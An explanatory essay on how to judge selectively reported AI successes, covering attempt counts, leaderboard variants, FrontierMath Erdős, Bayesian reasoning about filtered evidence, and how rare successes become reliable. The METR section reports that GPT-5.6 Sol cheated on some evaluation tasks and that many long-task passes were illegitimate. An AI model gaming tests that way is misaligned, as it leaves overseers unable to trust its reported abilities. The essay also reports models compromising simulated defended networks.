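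"Our model solved five of ten" would therefore combine the successes of several versions of the model, which made varying numbers of attempts. The number of successes was also uncertain, because OpenAI at first thought its proof of another problem was probably correct and later concluded that it was wrong. The company said the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be, and outsiders know these details only because it described them.

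The number of versions tried matters even when each one gets a fair test. Chatbot Arena is a website that publicly ranks models using visitors' votes on which of two unnamed models gave the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. Companies with this kind of access could publish only their best variant's score.

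Some of the advantage is luck. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only because of who happened to vote on what, the best score will on average be about two standard errors above the true level. Scoring the chosen version again on fresh votes removes that part. The rest of the advantage is real, since some of the 27 probably were better, but a reader who sees one entry on the ranking can't tell that 26 others were tested. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

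Testers can also vary the prompt and the surrounding software, often called a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The run with the higher score also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. ARC Prize published both scores. If a company had tried both harnesses and published only the 99.9%, its claim would have been true of the model at its best, but a customer with a different harness could get a result much closer to 62.7%.

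Human steering makes several attempts look like one. If a mathematician reads a draft, sees that it isn't working and tells the model to try another approach, the first attempt has been discarded, even though the log shows one conversation. OpenAI said that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. That rules out most steering of this kind. But Free Press Journal lists exceptions to the usual procedure, including a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, one of the most studied objects in mathematics. To find out how the model did on its own, a reader has to check whether the result that made the news was one of these exceptions.

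A single attempt can also hide many failures if it uses a lot of computing power. In First Proof's second batch, a ProofCouncil run on a problem counted as one attempt, just like a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro. But the run involved many model calls, which could include what would have counted as dozens of failed attempts if a person had made the calls by hand. For this reason, successes per dollar is often a better measure than successes per attempt, though prices change and companies can run their own models for less than customers pay.

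Some successes also depend on solutions that people had already published. Several times an AI system "solved" a problem listed as open, and someone then found the solution in the literature, as happened with a claim by OpenAI researchers in October 2025. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao also warns against reading much into a problem's age. A problem may have gone unsolved for 50 years because nobody paid attention to it. Readers who don't know how many mathematicians tried such a problem may wrongly assume that many failed.

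Borderline cases are harder to judge. In First Proof's second batch, the mathematician Richard Schwartz contributed a problem related to one he had solved in a published paper, worded so that no system could use his published results directly. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting the proof in his paper, and Abouzaid and colleagues report that two of them never cited him. Recognising that an old proof can be adapted, and then adapting it, is real mathematical work, but it is a smaller feat than finding the original idea. Schwartz had spent about four years, off and on, on the original problem, and he expected that a good graduate student who knew his solution could solve the new one fairly quickly.

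### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI published a test in September 2026 that leaves few of these gaps. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the AI solutions to open problems announced up to then as "a numerator without a denominator". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 conjectures that seemed to him the most difficult and interesting from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Each had to be one that a person could publish in a high-level journal for resolving.

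Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had no human help or internet access, but it had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

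Even with everything fixed in advance, the testers had to decide which successes to count. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers calculated its spending using an earlier model's prices. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high, so it had a larger budget than intended. It disproved a third conjecture during the run, but the testers excluded it because its true cost was $405, above the $300 limit. With a $500 limit, the same run would have scored 3 of 68 instead of 2.

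The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 10% for 2 successes in 68, and zero to about 5% for 0 successes in 68. These intervals overlap, so the scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better than any one of the others. If Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good and had two successes between them, Astra would have both by chance one time in four.

The interval roughly estimates how much the score might have differed if Bloom had picked another 68 problems of the same kind. It treats the conjectures as independent, which isn't quite right. Three of them concern the same unknown number, and seven problems concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which every pair has a different sum), so one new idea could conceivably settle several at once. The interval doesn't apply to open Erdős problems in general, because Bloom deliberately chose hard ones.

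Luck from one attempt to the next is a separate matter, and here Epoch AI has unusually good data. The testers ran Astra many more times on the same conjectures, with larger budgets and some changes to the setup. They warn that these attempts don't count as a benchmark score. Across all attempts, including the scored run, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once:

| Conjecture | Result | Resolved in | Cost of each solution |
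|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

The testers tried 56 of the other 63 conjectures between two and five times each. All 172 attempts failed.

Astra succeeds on few problems, but it can succeed repeatedly on the same one. All ten of its attempts on #74 and #126 succeeded, so it would be wrong to call those two solutions lucky. Pooling all the attempts on conjectures that were tried more than once gives 14 successes in 192, or about 7%, but that isn't Astra's chance on any conjecture in the table. If every attempt had a 7% chance, the probability of six successes in six attempts on a given conjecture would be less than one in six million. The average combines a few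 conjectures that Astra can resolve dependably, a few that it sometimes resolves, and many on which nobody has seen it succeed.

Every solution to #74 and #126 cost less than $300, and every solution to the other three conjectures cost more, so Astra would probably resolve the same two and score 3% again if Epoch AI repeated the scored run. This is less certain because the budget display, which Astra used to pace its work, understated its spending. The repeats also make the comparison with the other four models much more convincing than the scores alone do. Those models each failed once on #74 and once on #126, eight failures in total, while Astra never failed on either.

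The "1 of 3" entries need more caution, because the table includes a conjecture only if Astra resolved it at least once. Its chance of resolving #548 on a given attempt is probably lower than one in three. The 172 failures also don't show that Astra can't resolve the other 56 conjectures, because it tried each one only about three times. If it had a one-in-three chance at a conjecture, it would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. A few of the 56 may be like #548.

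Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the scored run. The attempts together resolved two and a half times as many conjectures as the scored run, at about eleven times the cost. An announcement that Astra had resolved five significant open conjectures, one of them for $47, would be true, but the average cost was about $44,000 per resolved conjecture. That average is harsh because it includes the cost of solving #74 five more times after the first, but it also includes the cost of the failures.

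Adamczewski and Bloom calculate a more favorable figure using only the scored run. At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000. They consider that modest for an important open problem, and it probably is if the customer doesn't mind which problem gets solved. But a mathematician who cares only about #548 can't be confident that $10,000 will buy a solution, and one who cares about a conjecture that Astra has failed on five times may not be able to buy a solution at all.

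The other four models scored zero partly because of how the list was made. Bloom could choose only from problems that were still open in August 2026, after people had spent many months trying AI systems on the problems on his website. Epoch AI reports his rough estimate that AI had by then solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. A list made a year earlier would have included those problems, and some of the older models might then have scored above zero. Requiring a Lean proof also lowers scores, because a model could find a correct argument and run out of money before it finished formalising it. When an OpenAI model resolved another famous Erdős problem in May 2026, its proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

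By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in OpenAI's October release. This figure isn't comparable to Astra's 3% because it includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, with any number of attempts and any budget. Still, one model's 3% success rate at $300 an attempt was a poor guide to how many of the conjectures would remain open two months later.

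### Why published success rates don't line up

GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10 problems in First Proof's third batch for $36 in total. Within about six weeks, it scored 70% on this test of research mathematics and 3% on another, where it had far more money to spend per problem. Most of the difference must come from the problems and the rules, because the use of a pre-release version in one of the runs can hardly explain it.

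The same applies when comparing Astra's 3% with the 7 of 10 problems from First Proof's second batch and the 1% to 2% from the database of Erdős attempts. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up that database to record failures as well as successes.

| | Database of Erdős attempts | FrontierMath Erdős | First Proof, second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Open Erdős problems of every difficulty | 68 open conjectures chosen as difficult and interesting | 10 problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 8 pages |
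| Who tried | Mostly GPT-5.2 Pro | Five models, scored separately | Four systems, results combined |
| Budget | Not fixed | $300 per attempt | None fixed; $8 to $951 per problem |
| What counts as success | Depends on later review by mathematicians | A proof that passes a computer check | Referees call it flawless or ask for minor revisions |
| Success rate | 1–2% | 3% for Astra, 0% for the others | 70% for at least one system |

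The biggest difference is still that First Proof's problems had known, short solutions, while a few open conjectures may have no proof or disproof within the usual axioms. A system that fails on a First Proof problem has missed a solution that a person found, which isn't true of a system that fails on one of Bloom's open conjectures.

The problems in each list were also selected differently. First Proof's contributors tried their problems on several strong models beforehand, and none of those models solved any of the ten that went into the test. The organisers dropped one candidate because a model's answer immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a reference from which the answer quickly followed. This selection made the test harder than a random sample of research problems with short proofs. The database has the opposite bias, because it includes many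 obscure problems that hardly anyone had attempted. Tao pointed out that one or two percent of more than 600 open problems (roughly 6 to 12) is still an impressively large number of contributions, but he saw no sign that the median Erdős problem was within reach.

The word "solved" doesn't mean the same thing in each case. On the database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, it means only that the model claimed a solution in its output. Reviewers can then give the attempt labels such as incorrect, trivial, already known, or formally correct but beside the point of the problem. Someone who counted the "solved" entries without reading the labels would be counting the model's own claims of success. First Proof's referees could pass a proof with errors if they were confident that any competent specialist could fix them. The same proof would fail on FrontierMath Erdős, as would a valid proof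 that the model hadn't managed to write in Lean.

Even with Lean, it can still be unclear what to count, because someone has to decide what the statement should be. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss an earlier project by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran an AI agent on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems. The agent resolved nine (2.5%). But some of the statements were parts or variants of the same problem, so the nine belonged to seven problems, and only four of those were resolved unambiguously.

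Failures need a definition as well. Epoch AI left out additional attempts that technical faults cut short. In First Proof's second batch, ProofCouncil submitted nothing on one problem for technical reasons, so the referees graded 39 solutions instead of 40. Momus, another of the systems, was graded on what it produced even though its developers reported that faults had corrupted at least four calls during its run. With only ten problems, one or two decisions like these can change a success rate by 10 or 20 percentage points.

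Finally, the 70% is the combined result of four systems, while the 3% is the result of one model with one attempt. Pooling systems raises the success rate for the same reason that repeating attempts does. First Proof (2026) reports that, for each of the ten problems in the third batch, at least one of the five systems gave a correct answer. "AI solves ten out of ten research problems" would have been a true headline, although no single system solved them all. The comparable figure for FrontierMath Erdős is the share of conjectures that at least one of the five models resolved in the scored run. That share is still 2 of 68, because the other four models resolved no conjectures that Astra hadn't.

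## How far a selected success should change your mind

Someone who hears only about a success doesn't know how many attempts failed. A success picked from many attempts is weak evidence that a model is reliable, but it can still be strong evidence that the model can now do the task at least occasionally. In some fields, models have gone from rare successes to dependable ones within a year.

### The same three heads

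Under Bayes' rule, a listener weighing two hypotheses should multiply their starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio of 25 turns even odds into 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Each head doubles the odds that the coin is biased towards heads, and each tail halves them. Someone who never lies flips the coin ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin is biased towards heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to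 mention.

In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), Zack Davis calculated two of the possible answers. If the speaker would have reported those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds that the coin is heads-biased. The odds are then 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails. The odds are then 1 to 16, a probability of 0.06.

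A press office is more like a speaker who reports three heads whenever there are at least three to report. A heads-biased coin gives at least three heads in ten flips 99.7% of the time, and a tails-biased coin does so 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so the report raises the probability that the coin is heads-biased only from 0.5 to 0.59. Evidence is selected when someone passes it on because of the conclusion it supports. Yudkowsky's rule for such evidence is to ask how likely this speaker was to say this, instead of how likely the reported event was.

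The same calculation works for the invented company. Suppose a reader thinks its model is equally likely to be a strong one, which repairs the fault in 50% of attempts, or a weak one, which repairs it in 2%. If the company had committed in advance to reporting one particular attempt, a success would have a likelihood ratio of 50/2, or 25, and the reader should be 96% sure that the model is strong. But if the company would announce any success it got in 100 attempts, a strong model would almost certainly lead to an announcement, and a weak one would have an 87% chance of doing so. The likelihood ratio is then 1.15, and the reader should be 54% sure that the model is strong.

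The reader's confidence that the model is strong should fall steeply at first as the number of attempts behind the announcement grows. It should be 85% with ten attempts and 66% with 35. With 300 attempts, the announcement is almost no evidence of whether the model is strong or weak, because either would have produced a success.

Most readers don't know how many attempts there were, so they have to average over the possibilities. A reader who thinks the company equally likely to have tried once or 100 times should end up 63% sure. That is much closer to the 54% for 100 attempts than to the 96% for one, because a weak model rarely succeeds in a single try and so rarely gives the company anything to announce. Even a moderate suspicion of selection should therefore remove most of the weight a reader gives to a reported success.

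Davis uses a coin that lands heads 99% of the time to show how much selective reporting can mislead. Ten thousand flips give about 100 tails, enough for a selective reporter to persuade a trusting audience that the coin nearly always lands tails. Similarly, a model that succeeds at 1% of ten thousand tasks gives its maker about 100 true success stories, or roughly two a week for a year. Hearing from many people doesn't correct for this if they all select in the same direction. Davis worries more about shared incentives than about a few dishonest reporters. The habit Tao described, of sharing AI successes and forgetting failures, is one such incentive.

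Outsiders can sometimes confirm that a target was fixed in advance. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Zvi notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that people could reasonably ask of earlier results whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign, and a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035. That rules out selection among problems, but not earlier failed attempts on the same problem. Alpöge also chose the initial approach, so the proof is evidence about what Claude can do with an expert guiding it.

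### Measuring how misleading a claim is

We can measure how misleading a claim is by the difference between what a trusting hearer concludes from it and what the full record supports. A trusting hearer, in this sense, treats a reported success as if the speaker had chosen which attempt to report before knowing the result.

In the company's case, that hearer is 96% sure that the model is the strong one and so expects a repair in about 48% of attempts. The full record of 2 successes in 100 attempts practically rules out the strong model, which has a 50% success rate and would do that badly less than once in 10²⁶ sets of 100 attempts. The record supports an expectation of 2%, so the announcement is misleading by 46 percentage points.

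A hearer who knows that the company would announce any success in 100 attempts expects a repair about 28% of the time, which is also far too high. But they expected 26% before reading the announcement, so it raised their estimate by less than two points. The company therefore did little to mislead them, though it left them uninformed.

The measure doesn't depend on what the company intended, and it varies with the audience. A trusting but pessimistic hearer, who starts out 1% sure that the model is strong, expects about 12% after the announcement and is wrong by 10 points instead of 46. A hearer can also underestimate the model. GPT-6 Astra resolved one of Epoch AI's conjectures in all six attempts, and a trusting hearer told about only one of those attempts would expect too little of it on that conjecture.

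A single number doesn't show how much an error matters. An error of 46 points is an annoyance to someone who can discard a bad patch, but much worse for someone who has dismissed their engineers. Someone also needs the full record to calculate the number, which raises the question of why a company with a good record would ever keep it private.

### Why silence doesn't always count against the speaker

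In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that sellers can't gain by hiding bad news. Suppose four companies have models that repair old faults 90%, 50%, 10% and 2% of the time. Each company can publish its logs for free, and nobody can fake them.

1. If buyers assume that a silent company is average, they expect 38% from it. The companies at 90% and 50% then do better by publishing.
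2. Buyers realise that only the other two are silent, so they now expect 6% from a silent company. The company at 10% publishes too.
3. The only company left is the one at 2%. Its silence tells buyers as much as its logs would.

Economists call this process unravelling. If it always worked, an announcement that left out the number of attempts would mislead nobody, because everyone would assume the worst. Gricean reasoning about the same omission leads to the opposite conclusion. Grice's readers think the company is trying to inform them, so they assume it would have mentioned a terrible failure rate. Grossman's and Milgrom's buyers assume the worst because they think the company is trying to sell them something.

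Unravelling requires buyers to know that the company has the information. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed what happens when they don't. Suppose half of all companies never count their attempts and so have nothing to publish, and the other half have the same four success rates as before. Buyers can't tell a company that didn't count from one that is hiding its count. The companies at 10% and 2% stay silent, and buyers should expect a success rate of about 27% from any silent company, so the company at 2% now benefits from hiding its count.

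This condition often fails for AI announcements. When OpenAI published ten results from Astra in August 2026, Willison could see that it had left out the number of failures, but he could not tell whether it had a clear count. OpenAI's account of its First Proof attempts describes several model versions and staff suggesting retries, so it is plausible that a company sometimes has no clear count to give.

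Unravelling also fails if hearers are naive. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021). In each round, one player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing. The other player then guessed it. Guessers earned more for accuracy, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, senders reveal every number except 1, so a guesser who hears nothing should guess 1. In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones, and many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. They became more suspicious when the experimenters repeatedly told them what the hidden numbers had been. Readers of press releases seldom get that feedback, because the logs are rarely published.

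Film distributors sometimes keep a film from critics until its release, and cinema-goers should take this as a bad sign. *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), a study of 1,303 films by Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, found that withholding a film was associated with 10% to 30% more revenue at the American box office, and with disappointed audiences.

### Weak evidence can still be useful

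A success is still some evidence of what an AI can do, even when a company chose to report it. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to throw out any evidence one dislikes. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) explains that making a convincing case for something false is hard, and people with ordinary resources often can't do it. A convincing case is therefore some evidence for its conclusion, even if the person making it decided on the conclusion first.

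A selected success favors neither of two hypotheses only if the announcement was equally probable under both, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. After 300 attempts, the announcement is almost equally probable from a model that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 2% of the time, because both will almost certainly have succeeded at least once. But it is much more probable from the 2% model than from one that can't do the task at all.

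The same announcement that was nearly useless for telling a strong model from a weak one can be almost decisive evidence that a model has some ability rather than practically none. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that the company's model repairs the fault in 2% of attempts, and a 99% chance that its success rate is one in a million. In 100 attempts, a model with the 2% rate has an 87% chance of at least one success, while a model with the one-in-a-million rate has a chance of about 1 in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is over 8,000, so one announced success should raise the sceptic's probability for the 2% rate from 1% to about 99%, even though the company selected that success.

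This calculation assumes that the success is real. If there is a 1% chance that the company would announce a repair because of an error, such as a test that passes a bad patch or an engineer who quietly helped, the likelihood ratio falls to about 86. The sceptic's confidence should then rise from 1% to only 46%. For surprising results, checking that the success happened as described can therefore matter more than finding the denominator. A computer-checked proof in Lean removes most of the doubt about whether the result is correct, but not about how much a person contributed.

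As Yudkowsky notes, a court relies on each side to supply what the other leaves out. Many critics of AI companies have a motive to publish failures, but they can't see the companies' logs. They can test a model once it is released, but for an internal model, like the one behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, they have only what the company publishes.

### From rare to reliable

A buyer can do little with a 2% success rate. The strongest defence of announcing it anyway is that a first success often comes shortly before dependable ones. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two Firefox attacks in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview then produced 181. Two known methods can turn rare successes into common ones, and both require a way to recognise a success.

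One way to get a success is to try many times. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues ran models on the same tasks up to 10,000 times. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real bugs in open-source software with one attempt per bug, and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43%. Pythia-160M, a tiny model even then, solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems with one attempt per problem, and 57% with 10,000.

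Those figures count a task as solved if any attempt was right. Software tests could identify a correct bug fix among the attempts. For the mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues also tried picking the most common answer or having another model score the attempts. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, although the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing.

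The other way is training. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program grades them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce. At a 2% success rate, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success that training can reinforce.

Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether the training does anything more. Yang Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after the training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly increased how often models gave answers the original models could already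 reach, and lost a few others.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia disagreed in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model for longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it learned to solve some tasks that the original model had failed on every attempt. Xumeng Wen and colleagues also objected that untrained models often reach a correct final answer by faulty reasoning. When they counted only correct answers with sound reasoning, the untrained models' advantage disappeared.

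Yue and colleagues' result supports the defence of rare success claims, though people usually cite it as a limit on what AI training can achieve. If training mostly makes rare answers frequent, then an answer that a model finds 2% of the time is one its successor may well find most of the time. If Liu and colleagues are right, some tasks with no successes at all may also become possible, so there won't always be a rare success beforehand to serve as a warning.

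### How long the change takes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best general evidence on speed. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model has an even chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes a human expert. To estimate it, METR runs the model on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is where the same curve crosses 80%.

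These are the figures that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
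| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has few tasks of that length.

The 80% horizon is between four and ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR finds that the two grow at very similar rates, and the 50% horizon has been doubling about every 129 days. A fourfold gap takes two doublings to close and a tenfold gap takes a little over three, so the best models should go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time in roughly 8 to 14 months. Progress on tasks of about three hours seems to have been faster. GPT-5's 50% horizon was a little over two hours in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's was nearly five in November, and Mythos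 Preview's 80% horizon reached three hours the following April.

A task with a 2% success rate is much further from being routine. If METR's curve keeps its shape at low success rates, going from 2% to 50% takes between two and just over three years, almost three times as long as going from 50% to 80%. Few tasks in METR's set are long enough to test that part of the curve, so this is a rough guess at a typical pace. Still, it suggests that anyone who expects a 2% success to be routine by next year needs a reason to think the task is unusual.

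These rates are averages over many tasks. Of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So "half the time" partly means "on half the tasks", as with Astra and the Erdős conjectures.

The two horizons have grown at similar rates, which supports both sides of the argument about rare successes. Models do become reliable at tasks they once did only sometimes, after a delay. But the ratio between the horizons isn't shrinking, so at any given time the longest tasks a model can sometimes do are well beyond those it can do dependably. Companies naturally announce the longest ones. A reader should expect the newest feat to be unreliable when it is announced, even if models can now repeat last year's feats reliably.

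The newest models are missing from the table. METR could not produce a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in mid-2026, because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that its 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR also reviewed runs that had passed automatic scoring on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, so a trend in pass rates reflects a trend in real ability only if someone checks how the models passed.

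### Two fast cases: networks and theorems

No model could complete the expert-level hacking challenges set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Mythos Preview captured the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version captured it in 6 of 10. The next best model had never finished it and had completed an average of 16 steps. The newer version also captured Cooling Tower, an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The earlier version had never captured it.

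AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the December results on the hardest one, a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra captured it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never captured it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

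In under eight months, the best result went from 3 in 10 on a weakly defended network to all 12 completed runs on a better defended one. This doesn't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time. But even 78% would be a large increase from 3 in 10.

The test conditions helped the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a configuration error let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test should not be taken as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible,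 and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

Success on Zero Energy went from never to always between one tested model and the next, so anyone waiting for a rare first success on that network would have had no warning. The 3 in 10 success rate on the earlier range was a better warning, as was the number of steps models completed before any of them finished.

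Other security tests show less uniform progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI security risks. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates were 14% on easy challenges, 15% on medium ones and 17% on hard ones. GPT-6 Astra's were 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the elite category. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, but GPT-6 Astra did not, so one model's success rate is a poor guide to what the next model will do.

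Discoveries may also take longer to affect the world than to pass a test. In an August review, METR (2026) found that databases of known software vulnerabilities were growing much faster than databases of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited.

The change in mathematics was as quick, but different in kind. When OpenAI published its ten Astra results in August 2026, one guess, in a comment at Understanding AI, was that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. By then, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems on Epoch AI's list of open problems. METR considered an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure, and suggested a crude test: counting solutions to problems on lists made beforehand.

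djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published a count of this sort in December, using a list ranked by how often papers mention each open problem. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for one year was four. Sceptics had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which would make the results less general. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

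The ranking doesn't depend on what AI had solved, so the count isn't a collection of selected successes. But it pools everyone's attempts, so it isn't any model's success rate either. The same is true of the 25% of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures that people and AI systems had solved by late October. Astra's 3% on those conjectures is a better guide to what one model achieves in one attempt.

A model with a low success rate per attempt can change mathematics without ever becoming reliable, because a theorem needs only one correct proof. Once someone has that proof, the failed attempts don't make it less useful. A network attacker is in a similar position, except that failed attempts may alert the defenders.

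### A slow case: self-driving cars

In October 2016, Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. It also released a video of a car driving itself, with a caption saying the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which didn't happen. In January 2023, Reuters reported testimony about the video by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software. He testified that the car had followed a route the team had mapped beforehand, that drivers had taken over in practice runs, and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself.

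Google's self-driving project, which became the company Waymo, had a more impressive first success. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area five years later, in October 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. By the spring of 2025, almost ten years after Mahan's ride, it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several cities. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the car to supervise.

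The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onward, would have seen the expectations of 2016 as an example of what he called the first-step fallacy. This is the assumption that an early success is the first step on a continuous path to the goal, so that reaching the goal only requires more of the same work. In a 2012 paper he quoted his brother Stuart, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

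Self-driving cars only partly support Dreyfus. Waymo's demonstration did lead to a working service, so there was a path, but it was long because driving requires a level of reliability that no demonstration can establish. A car that completes 99.9% of ten-mile trips without a serious error makes one serious error every 10,000 miles, which many American drivers cover in less than a year. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. That would take 100 cars driving day and night about twelve and a half years.

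A company can run an AI on a software fault 100 times and throw away 98 patches, but a drive can't be retried after a crash. The car has to handle roadworks, odd weather and other people's mistakes as they come. Mahan's ride showed that a car could drive itself through Austin. It provided hardly any evidence about how the car would handle the rare situations on which safety depends, because one ride contains few of them.

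### Which rare successes become common quickly

In the fast cases, success is easy to recognise reliably. A program can confirm that an attacker controls a network, Lean can check a proof, and tests can check a software repair, at least roughly. These checks let people pick out the good attempts today and let companies train the next model to produce more of them. Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". METR's results are consistent with this, since AI agents succeed substantially less often when people judge all of their work than when it is scored automatically.

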